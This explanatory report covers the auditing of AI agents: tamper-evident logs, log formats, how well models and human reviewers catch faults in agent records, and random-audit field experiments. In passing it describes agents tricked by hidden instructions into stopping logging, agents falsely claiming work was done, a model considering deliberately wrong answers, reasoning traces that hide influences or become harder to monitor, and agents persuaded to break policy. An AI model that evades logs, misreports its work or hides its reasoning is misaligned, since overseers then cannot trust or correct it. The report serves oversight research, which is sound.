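In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose a system built on this idea. They tested a prototype by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at every position except the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Adding a combined hash for each batch of 100 entries exposed changes there too. Neither method could expose someone who showed different versions of the log to different people, since each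 version was consistent. To catch this, the prototype published the combined hashes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls.

The protection adds little overhead. The full prototype added a median of about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes of storage for each one. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that publishing the hashes on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. They think a hash chain in storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and they reserve the blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party.

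### What a valid chain leaves open

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If the agent writes "confirmed new account by phone" without making the call, the chain will preserve the false statement.

The chain also cannot show that the log is complete. If the agent pays through a route that bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for the payment and no link breaks. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly leave completeness out of their goals. In practice, investigators of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had to deal with both falsified and missing records.

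An agent's log is more reliable when the recorder is outside the agent's reach. If the agent writes its own log, any fault in the agent can also affect the evidence. An agent that can edit files might delete an entry while tidying up, or follow an instruction hidden in an invoice to stop logging. A safer design puts the recorder in a gateway between the agent and its tools and gives the agent no password for the log. The agent can act only by sending requests, such as a request to make a payment, through the gateway, which records each request and response directly instead of relying on the agent's account of them.

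Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that if someone takes over the gateway itself, nobody can trust new log entries, although copies and hashes stored elsewhere still protect the earlier ones.

The affected systems' own logs help show whether the record of an agent's actions is complete. If the bank lists 10,003 payments for a day and the gateway recorded 10,000, three payments bypassed the gateway. An investigator can find this by comparing the two lists, without reading a transcript. The comparison is most useful if different people control the two logs, because a forger would then have to change both.

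### Two proposals for what to record

Hash chains protect whatever an operator chooses to record, but no accepted standard specifies what operators should record for agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The single-author draft, dated March 2026, is not an adopted standard and expired on 29 September under its own terms.

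Each entry in Sharif's format records the agent, its software version, the time, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous entry. In his worked example, a payment agent transfers £500 in 1.21 seconds, and six entries cover the start of the session, a sanctions check, its result, the decision to approve, the payment and the close of the session.

From these six entries, an investigator could tell that the sanctions check came back clear before the agent paid and which written policy the agent applied, but not who received the money. To protect personal data, the format stores only a hash of the payment's parameters, so operators who want the original data must keep it in a separate system. An investigator can use the hash to check that the stored copy is genuine, but not to recover the data if that copy is lost. The example also records the response to the sanctions check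 but not the bank's response to the payment, so the only evidence of the payment's effect is a single field marked "success".

Privacy law may require an operator to erase personal data, which is awkward for any tamper-evident log. Sharif's solution replaces the entry with a marker containing the original's hash and the reason for deletion, so the chain can still be verified. An investigator can see that an entry once existed. But someone with permission to create these markers could also use one to remove an embarrassing entry, and the investigator would need other records to find out what it contained.

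*Agent Flight Recorder* keeps more. Its entries separately record the action the model proposed, the command that ran and what changed as a result. They also include the rules that applied, any human approval, the documents the agent had read, the software versions and who delegated the task. The full content is encrypted, and the operator can release the key to a single event without exposing the others.

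Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the safety check that had evaluated the harmful action. A text search returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote the failure and the questions themselves and compared their system with plain text logs, so the advantage over a good commercial logging product could be much smaller.

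Neither proposal keeps the reasoning trace in readable form. Sharif's format can include a hash of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because traces vary between models and raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and because some providers' contracts may forbid storing them. An operator using either design could learn a good deal about what its agent did, but would need other records to investigate why.

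### How ready current agents are

Nian and colleagues used a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects to find out how far existing agent software falls short. The scan found 617 security problems, 269 of them rated critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

These numbers measure security rather than the quality of logs. Nian and colleagues argue that software that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That is plausible, but a tool that accepts unchecked input could still log every call in full. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. The scan gives reason to suspect that the projects' records would be poor, but an investigator would have to look at the records to know.

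They have stronger evidence that better recording is practical. They tested a gateway that checks each tool call against the operator's rules, allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed entry to a hash chain. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. An invoice run with ten tool calls would take about 0.08 seconds longer, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model spends generating text.

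The gateway blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. By the rule of three, blocking all 48 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%, if real attacks resemble the prepared ones. The gateway recorded which agent made a call but only part of the chain of delegation that led to it.

In a third set of experiments, Nian and colleagues tested what an investigator can recover when the logs are missing. Their method slightly adjusts an agent's choice of words as it writes, leaving a statistical pattern that someone with the right key can detect later. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all identifying information, agent-level accuracy was 22–24%, compared with 0–4% for other methods. Guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, so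 22–24% is no better than chance unless the test used a stricter measure than naming the agent.

The method also must be in place before anything goes wrong, and it identifies who wrote a piece of text rather than who made a payment. Nian and colleagues don't present it as a substitute for logging. They developed all three of the tools they tested, and acknowledge that they have not yet completely audited a single working system.

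### How well models find the fault in a log

Even a complete and genuine log needs interpretation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming the last visible error, because the mistake that caused it may have happened much earlier. In the invoice case, the last visible error is the payment, but the agent went wrong when it accepted the new bank details.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find the mistakes that cause agents to fail. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts identified the decisive error, which the paper defines as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure. The experts were unsure about 15–30%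 of their labels, so a model that disagrees with a label is not always wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then read the logs in three ways: the whole log at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. Reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent most often, 53.5% of the time. Reading one step at a time was best for finding the decisive step, but found it only 14.2% of the time. In short logs, reading everything at once found the step less often than random guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found it close to 0% of the time.

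The methods did better on easier questions. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, reading the whole log at once gave an acceptable answer 43% of the time on logs from their one hand-built system. All three methods also identified which of that system's agents caused the most failures. An operator might therefore learn from such a tool which agent to improve, but shouldn't use it to assign blame for a particular loss.

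*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find errors in 148 records of agents doing research and fixing software. Annotators had marked 841 errors, and models had to give both the location and the type of each. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Newer models have not solved this on their own. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.4 on whole TRAIL records. Of the errors the model reported, 14.6% had the right location and type in the research records and 1.4% in the longer software records. The figures rose to 61.6% and 63.8% when the same model judged each step separately, within a system that also examined the agent's overall plan. These appear to be among the best results on TRAIL in 2026, and they suggest that the method of reading a log matters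 more than the choice of model.

Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, the company that developed the system, so an independent test would be valuable. They measured the share of the system's error reports that were correct, not how many real errors it missed. TRAIL also contains far more errors than a normal log. About 29% of its steps include at least one, partly because Deshpande and colleagues gave some agents awkward constraints to provoke mistakes. On the invoice company's records, where nearly every step is correct, a much larger share of the reported errors could be false alarms.

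Kirgis and colleagues are more optimistic about models as log readers. They argue that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps. They advise replacing broad questions such as "why did the agent fail?" with a written test for a particular behaviour, and comparing the model's answers with human judgements on records that nobody used to develop the test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts with the purpose of the analysis, and stresses that a reader needs to know the full context of the task. For each run, an invoice company could check whether the agent changed bank details without a recorded confirmation. This question is narrower than those in Who&When and TRAIL, so models that score poorly on those benchmarks could still answer it well.

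### What a score can hide

Operators often judge agents by outcomes, such as the share of tasks completed, because outcomes are easier to check than logs. Kirgis and colleagues show that this can be misleading, based on a review of 13 models' logs from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers.

They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer marked correct conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. The models' average probability of succeeding at a task five times out of five was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The search began with tasks that almost every model failed, and dropping hard tasks would raise the average even if they were sound, so the result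 depends on the manual check that the tasks were faulty.

Scores can also hide weaknesses that appear in the logs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the logs showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often.

At the invoice company, the agent could have a high rate of correct payments even if it made some without checking the supplier's details, and those were correct only because no fraudster had tried that day. A reviewer who compares each payment with the invoice would approve them all. She would have to look at the tool calls to see that the agent had skipped the check.

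### Reasoning traces as evidence of motive

The reasoning trace is the most direct evidence of why an agent acted, and sometimes the only evidence. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately giving wrong answers but then answered honestly. A model that had never considered deception would have given the same final answer, so the difference was visible only in the trace.

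A trace may leave out what influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A) even where it was wrong, and they explained their wrong answers with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. In a separate test, where the prompt suggested a wrong answer, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points.

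*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar experiment on models trained to reason at length. The researchers put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

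These experiments used questions that a model could answer without writing much down. In a long task, the model has to track its work in the trace, so the trace may be more complete. It could still leave out an influence like the hints.

The presence of a statement in a trace is therefore more informative than its absence. If the invoice agent wrote "the new account doesn't match, but the invoice says it's urgent" before it paid, the investigator has a strong lead, which she can test by removing the claim of urgency and rerunning the agent. If urgency never appears in the trace, it may still have influenced the payment. A stated belief also needs support from the agent's actions, as Anthropic found after too readily accepting a model's claims that it was in a simulation.

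Traces may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessors', which fits the decline Taylor and colleagues had seen in pre-release tests. An operator that switches models would therefore need to test the traces again.

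## How well people review a system that rarely fails

A complete log is only useful if its reader notices what is wrong in it. Laboratory research suggests that people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare and when they have come to trust the machine they are checking. Reviewers are therefore likely to get worse as the agent becomes more reliable. The earlier calculations left this out, because they assumed that the invoice clerk recognises a fixed 80% of the faults she opens.

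### Why rare faults are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool in cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the share of items that contain a target. This adds to the clerk's sampling problem, because she opens few faulty invoices and may miss a larger share of those when faults are rare.

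The effect also seems to hold for trained professionals doing their real jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed a cancer, to the normal work of 14 breast radiologists. They spread the additions over nine months so that only about 1% of all the cases contained a cancer, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added mammograms. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases showed a cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

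That session differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful, which would make the real effect larger. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher estimates that rarity may explain about half the cancers that screening misses.

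Detection may fall further when faults are even rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches in a game where players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare items were not the same as the common ones, and some may have been harder to see. Still, ten bad invoices a day among 10,000 is a rate of 0.1%, which would put them in the rarer group.

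People seem to miss rare targets for several reasons. They stop searching sooner, their attention drifts, and they become less willing to call a doubtful item a target, which is sensible when nearly every doubtful item is harmless. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches where either 10% or 50% of the displays had a target. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

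Some experiments find that the low-prevalence effect is correctable or absent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many misses are hasty responses that people correct when given the chance. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, point out that allowing corrections helps in easy searches but not in difficult ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no low-prevalence effect even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. An undo button would therefore help a clerk who approves an invoice by reflex and immediately regrets it, but not one who never looked at the bank details.

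Several obvious remedies have failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which researchers made people wait before answering, showed them half the picture at a time, or used an eye tracker to tell them which areas they had not yet looked at. Adding a second reader has had mixed results, and Chen and Howe note that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too.

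Incentives work better: *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, although prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback* reports that both reduce the prevalence effect, but an employer could hardly give its staff false feedback for long. Telling a clerk to concentrate is unlikely to be enough. The researcher in Scientific American thinks people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this part of their behaviour.

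### Complacency when the automation usually works

Rare faults are hard to spot, even in work done entirely by a person. When a machine does the work, a reviewer who expects it to be right may also turn her attention elsewhere.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation affects performance. Participants in a computer flight simulation steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions and sometimes missed them. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

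This second result suggests that the flight-simulator participants could catch the failures but had moved their attention to the steering and the fuel, where they seemed to need it more. A clerk who checks invoices in an hour set aside for it is closer to the participants who only monitored, while one who checks them between phone calls is closer to those who missed failures. However, the participants only had to keep this up for a short experiment, and a clerk has to do it for years.

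Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in 2010 and also concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and wrote that simple practice does not overcome it. They judged that automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without properly checking it against other evidence, affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it.

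Seeing the automation fail seems to help. The review discusses training in which people experienced actual failures and afterwards checked the system's advice more thoroughly. The benefit may not last, if visual search is a guide. Chen and Howe report that people get better at detecting rare targets after a burst of frequent ones, but that the improvement wears off within a few dozen searches. If the same were true of invoices, a clerk who caught a fraud in the morning might be checking less carefully again by the afternoon.

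### What happens when people check an agent's work

Until recently, almost all of this evidence came from studies of people inspecting images or working in cockpits. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from three studies of people checking an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

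In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and reviewed its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. On another task, according to the log, the agent had put three items in a shopping basket. The participant believed this, but the basket held two.

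The second study used finished runs, which makes it closer to a spot check. Participants saw the agent's answer with one of three kinds of summary and could open the full log. They decided whether the answer was correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers recognised | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
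| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which points to a more general problem. A flowchart of sensible steps encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent visited the right website but not that it copied the wrong number. The sequence "opened invoice, checked supplier, scheduled payment" could reassure the clerk just as much.

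In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log and linked each requirement to its evidence. Participants checked eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes each and free use of the web. They judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary log, taking a little under four minutes in both cases. The reported figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the entire difference came from wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers with the new one.

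The new display helped people recognise wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the ordinary log. The researchers suspect that a column of green ticks contributed to this. They had written the summaries by hand from the agent's own account, so the summary showed a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. A summary written by a model from the same log could repeat these false claims and add new mistakes.

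Experts also miss many errors in automated judgements. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including wrong ratings that the researchers had planted. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Those who noticed a problem rarely changed their own ratings afterwards.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a person working with a team of agents on real laboratory equipment. In three experiments, the person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents that the paper calls cogs. Another agent may have caught some errors before the person had a chance to, so these percentages don't cleanly measure how well the person detects errors. The study also inferred errors from visible events, so it may have left out some that nobody noticed. Agents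 often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense, which suggests a useful division of labour.

Better tools can shorten a review without necessarily making it more accurate. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people looked up facts about agents' runs in two interfaces. With the newer one, they answered questions about how the agent had spent its time 59 seconds faster and questions about the files it had produced 74 seconds faster. This would help an investigator who already knows what to ask, but noticing that a file should not exist is a different skill from finding it quickly.

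Reviewers sometimes disagree even when they are careful. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators marked the faulty steps in agents' runs and had to give evidence for each. Their agreement was only 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An operator therefore has to decide what counts as a fault before it can measure how well its reviewers perform. Narrow written tests, like those Kirgis and colleagues recommend for models, should also help people agree.

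None of these experiments tested how performance changes as a person reviews more runs in a day. Faults were also much more common in them than in most offices. In the second and third browser studies, at least half of the answers were wrong, and participants knew that their task was to judge them. Their detection rates may therefore overstate how well a reviewer who finds one fault a fortnight would do, though a clerk who knows her suppliers would have an advantage these participants lacked.

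### Planting known faults to measure the reviewer

An operator can test how well its reviewers catch faults by planting some. Airports do this with threat image projection. As Becker and colleagues describe it, the system adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

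The same method would work for invoices. Suppose the company adds 50 fake invoices with known faults to the 3,000 that the clerk checks in a month, and she catches 40, giving a measured sensitivity of 80%. With only 50 tests, the true figure could plausibly be from about 66% to 90%. At 66%, a month in which she found no real faults would be compatible with about 15 bad invoices a day, rather than the 12.5 calculated earlier for 80%. Checking the fake invoices takes her an hour and forty minutes a month, at two minutes each.

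To insert test cases, the researchers in the mammogram study had to invent names, dates of birth and case numbers, attach suitable medical histories, and keep the cases out of official records. A company inserting fake invoices would likewise have to make sure that nobody paid them. The study's 50 cancers, spread over 14 radiologists, came to three or four each, enough to learn something about the department's performance but almost nothing about any one radiologist's. Evans and colleagues nevertheless suggest that hospitals could use the method routinely as an audit.

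Planted faults that are easier to spot than real ones make reviewers seem better at catching real faults than they are. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was wrong by two points, 41% when it was wrong by three, and 55% when it was wrong by four. Suppose an operator plants only glaring faults and measures a sensitivity of 55%, while the real faults are subtle and its reviewers catch only 29% of them. If the reviewers report 11 real faults, the operator will estimate that the work they reviewed contained 20, when the true number is about 38.

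Planting one kind of fault also may not help reviewers find other kinds. Becker and colleagues had 160 students look for two rare letters, T and O, in displays of similar shapes, and added test displays with a known target. When every test display contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other one. An invoice company that plants only duplicate payments would therefore learn how well its clerk detects duplicates. It might also train her to look for duplicates without helping her notice changed bank details.

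Past incidents are a good source of realistic faults to plant in a test, since the agent has actually made them. The operator can vary how obvious the planted faults are and report reviewers' sensitivity to each type separately. The operator can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of yet, so even a well-designed test measures only how reviewers handle known kinds of problems.

Planting faults may improve performance as well as measure it. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 people, Becker and colleagues found that test displays raised detection of real targets from 68% to 76%. People looked sooner at the items that resembled the common test target, but did not inspect more items overall. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common, not just from the feedback. If a company plants enough faults to keep its clerk alert, her score measures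 her performance with the planted faults present, and that performance may fall when the company stops adding them.

Chen and Howe are less enthusiastic about this use. In two laboratory experiments, each with 34 people, they compared a single reader who saw many added targets with the double reading that Australian breast screening uses. The added targets raised apparent prevalence from 4% to 44% and kept the workload about the same. In the more realistic experiment, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not convincingly improve. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

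That trade-off could still suit an invoice company. A false alarm about a mammogram can mean a frightening wait and further tests, while one about an invoice may only mean a phone call to the supplier. If a missed fault costs £4,200, a more suspicious clerk could save money even if she gets no better at telling faulty invoices from sound ones. The company should also plant some unusual but sound invoices, because otherwise a clerk who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

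### How far the laboratory resembles the office

A log reviewer has some advantages over the people in these experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts older studies of vigilance, in which people watched for signals that came and went, with screening, where the image stays until the expert moves on. A transcript also stays on the screen, and the clerk can search it, compare it with the bank's records, phone the supplier and ask a colleague. She is often checking something more specific than whether anything is wrong, such as whether two account numbers match, which is very different from looking for a faint shadow on a scan.

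However, extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it. Participants in the third browser study could repeat the agent's research themselves, and many did, but they still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Several said they would make less effort in everyday life. One participant in the first study said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent was not using the official website.

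Logs also contain many small mistakes that don't matter. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined the individual steps of agents doing online research. Annotators marked 17.4% of steps as errors in runs that failed, and 6.3% in runs that succeeded. Seeing harmless errors often may not protect the clerk from the low-prevalence effect when looking for a rare fraud. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which people often saw a water bottle, one of their targets, and were no better at finding a rare gun. The clerk could even learn from the harmless errors that an odd-looking step usually turns out fine.

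Office reviewers also get less feedback. A radiologist may eventually hear that a patient had cancer, and an airport screener learns at once that she has found a projected gun. A clerk who passes a fraudulent invoice hears nothing unless the real supplier complains. A month in which she missed five faults looks the same to her as a month without any, so she can grow more confident while catching a smaller share of the faults.

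Automated screening can make faults more common among the invoices the reviewer checks. In the earlier example, one in six flagged invoices was faulty, compared with one in a thousand in a random sample, so she should miss fewer faults when checking the flagged ones. This benefit depends on the screen producing few false alarms. In the example based on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, only about one flagged run in 260 was a real case, so a person reading those runs would again be looking for something they almost never find.

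## Field experiments with random audits

A reviewer who misses many faults can still lead people to make fewer if they know their faults might be caught. Laboratory studies of reviewers can't measure this effect, because X-ray images and finished transcripts don't change in response to inspection. Economists have measured it in the field by comparing road builders, factories and town governments that faced different audits.

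### Why the threat of a check can be enough

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. Someone who weighs gains against penalties will break a rule if the gain g is larger than the penalty F multiplied by the probability p of getting caught, so deterrence requires p × F > g.

Suppose a supplier considers adding £500 to an invoice. With the clerk's 1% sample and 80% sensitivity, p is 0.8%. If the company responds to padding only by refusing to pay the extra £500, the supplier loses nothing by trying. If the company also ends a contract worth £100,000 to the supplier, the expected penalty is £800, which is more than the £500 gain. If the total penalty is £10,000, the expected penalty is £80. To deter padding, the company would then have to catch more than 5% of padded invoices, which means checking more than 6% of all invoices.

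The probability in this formula is the supplier's own estimate, so a supplier who thinks the company checks everything may stay honest even while the clerk is on holiday.

### Why a predictable schedule invites misconduct

In game theory, an inspection game has one player who decides whether to check and another who decides whether to cheat. Suppose a check costs the company 60p and always reveals padding, and a supplier who gets caught loses £10,000. If the company always checks, the supplier never pads, and the checks seem to be a waste of money. But if the company then stops checking, the supplier starts padding.

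The game has an equilibrium only if both sides choose partly at random. The company checks 5% of invoices, which makes the supplier's expected penalty equal to the £500 gain. The supplier pads about one invoice in 833, which makes the company's expected saving from a check equal to the check's cost.

The company can do better by publicly committing to check 6%. Padding is then never profitable, so a calculating supplier stops. But the commitment is hard to keep, because the checks no longer find any padding and a short-staffed manager will be tempted to cut them.

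A predictable schedule loses much of the deterrent effect. Suppose the clerk makes all 3,000 of her monthly checks on invoices that arrive on the 1st. She opens 30% of that day's invoices and would catch 24% of any padded ones, so a sensible supplier would avoid padding on the 1st but could pad without risk on every other day. If she spreads the same checks randomly over the month, the chance of detection is 0.8% every day, which is enough to deter £500 of padding when the supplier risks losing a £100,000 contract.

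Fixed audit dates do less damage when a reviewer examines past records that nobody can alter. A factory inspector can measure only the smoke emitted during the visit, but a clerk who opens the log on the 1st can pick any invoice from the previous month. Her audit date can be predictable as long as nobody can predict which invoices she will pick.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality and a regulator that can learn the firm's quality only through costly inspections. Inspections both motivate the firm to maintain quality and give the regulator information. If the regulator mainly wants information, the best policy is to inspect at fixed intervals. If it mainly wants to motivate the firm, the best policy is to inspect at random with a constant hazard rate, so that the chance of an inspection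 tomorrow doesn't depend on when the last one took place.

Simple arithmetic helps to explain the difference. The table compares two policies that require the same number of visits on average.

| | A visit every 30 days | A 1-in-30 chance of a visit each day |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a visit the day after the last one | None | 1 in 30 |
| Average age of the latest findings | About 15 days | About 29 days |
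| Longest gap between visits | 30 days | No limit: about one gap in 20 exceeds 90 days |

With random inspections, a firm can never rule out a visit on any given day, but the regulator is left with older information. A 2018 draft by Varas and colleagues describes a way to implement their optimal policy. The regulator keeps one list of recently inspected firms and another of all the rest, and picks firms to inspect at random from the second list. An operator could do the same with suppliers, or with the teams that run its agents.

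In theory, regular inspections can motivate compliance better than random ones. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a case where the inspected party is also supposed to report its own failures. Compliance in the model is highest when inspections come in regular cycles, which the inspector suspends while the party admits to a problem.

### Road builders in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the threat of an audit in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, in randomly chosen subdistricts, officials learned before construction began that their project would certainly be audited and that the auditors would present their findings at a public village meeting.

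To measure theft independently of the audits, engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their pay. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. About 27.7% of the spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, and 19.2% in villages that expected an audit.

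The difference of 8.5 percentage points has a standard error of 4.4, so the true effect could plausibly be between about zero and 17 points. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the estimate was 9.1 points, and zero fell just outside the plausible range. One alternative analysis of the roads alone gave only 4.8 points.

The threat of the audits seems to have caused most of the improvement. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages already audited during construction did not differ significantly from those still waiting for their first audit.

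The auditors found little that would hold up in court. They reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a purchase without a proper tender. Within a subdistrict, however, villages that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' paperwork checklist had 5.5 percentage points less money missing, so gaps in the paperwork could help an auditor decide where to look harder.

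The auditors did not check who got jobs on the project, and the project head's relatives were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road in audited villages than in others. Olken suspects that officials partly replaced theft with hiring relatives, though officials who feared an audit might also have hired people they trusted to work well.

An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced the missing money by about $468. Olken suggests that an audit probability of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit for less, but his experiment did not test this.

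### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential already had to have an environmental audit every year, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories by assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

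Audit reports under the old system were largely false and understated pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the small particles in chimney smoke, but engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit (at least three-quarters of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollutant was within its limit. The rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, with a standard error of about four. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform did not simply attract more honest firms.

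The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). A few very high readings among the comparison factories contributed to this result, and capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

### Town governments in Brazil

Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited their use of federal money. Between 2003 and early 2015, it carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. By contrast, Indonesian officials knew an audit was coming, and factories in Gujarat knew when their auditors would visit.

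Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities facing their first audit with municipalities that had been audited before. Because audits were assigned by lottery, other differences between the groups should have been largely due to chance. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited group.

The Brazilian figure measures the effect that remains after an audit is over, when both groups face the same chance of another. That may be why it seems small beside the Indonesian result, where missing spending fell by about 30% of its original level.

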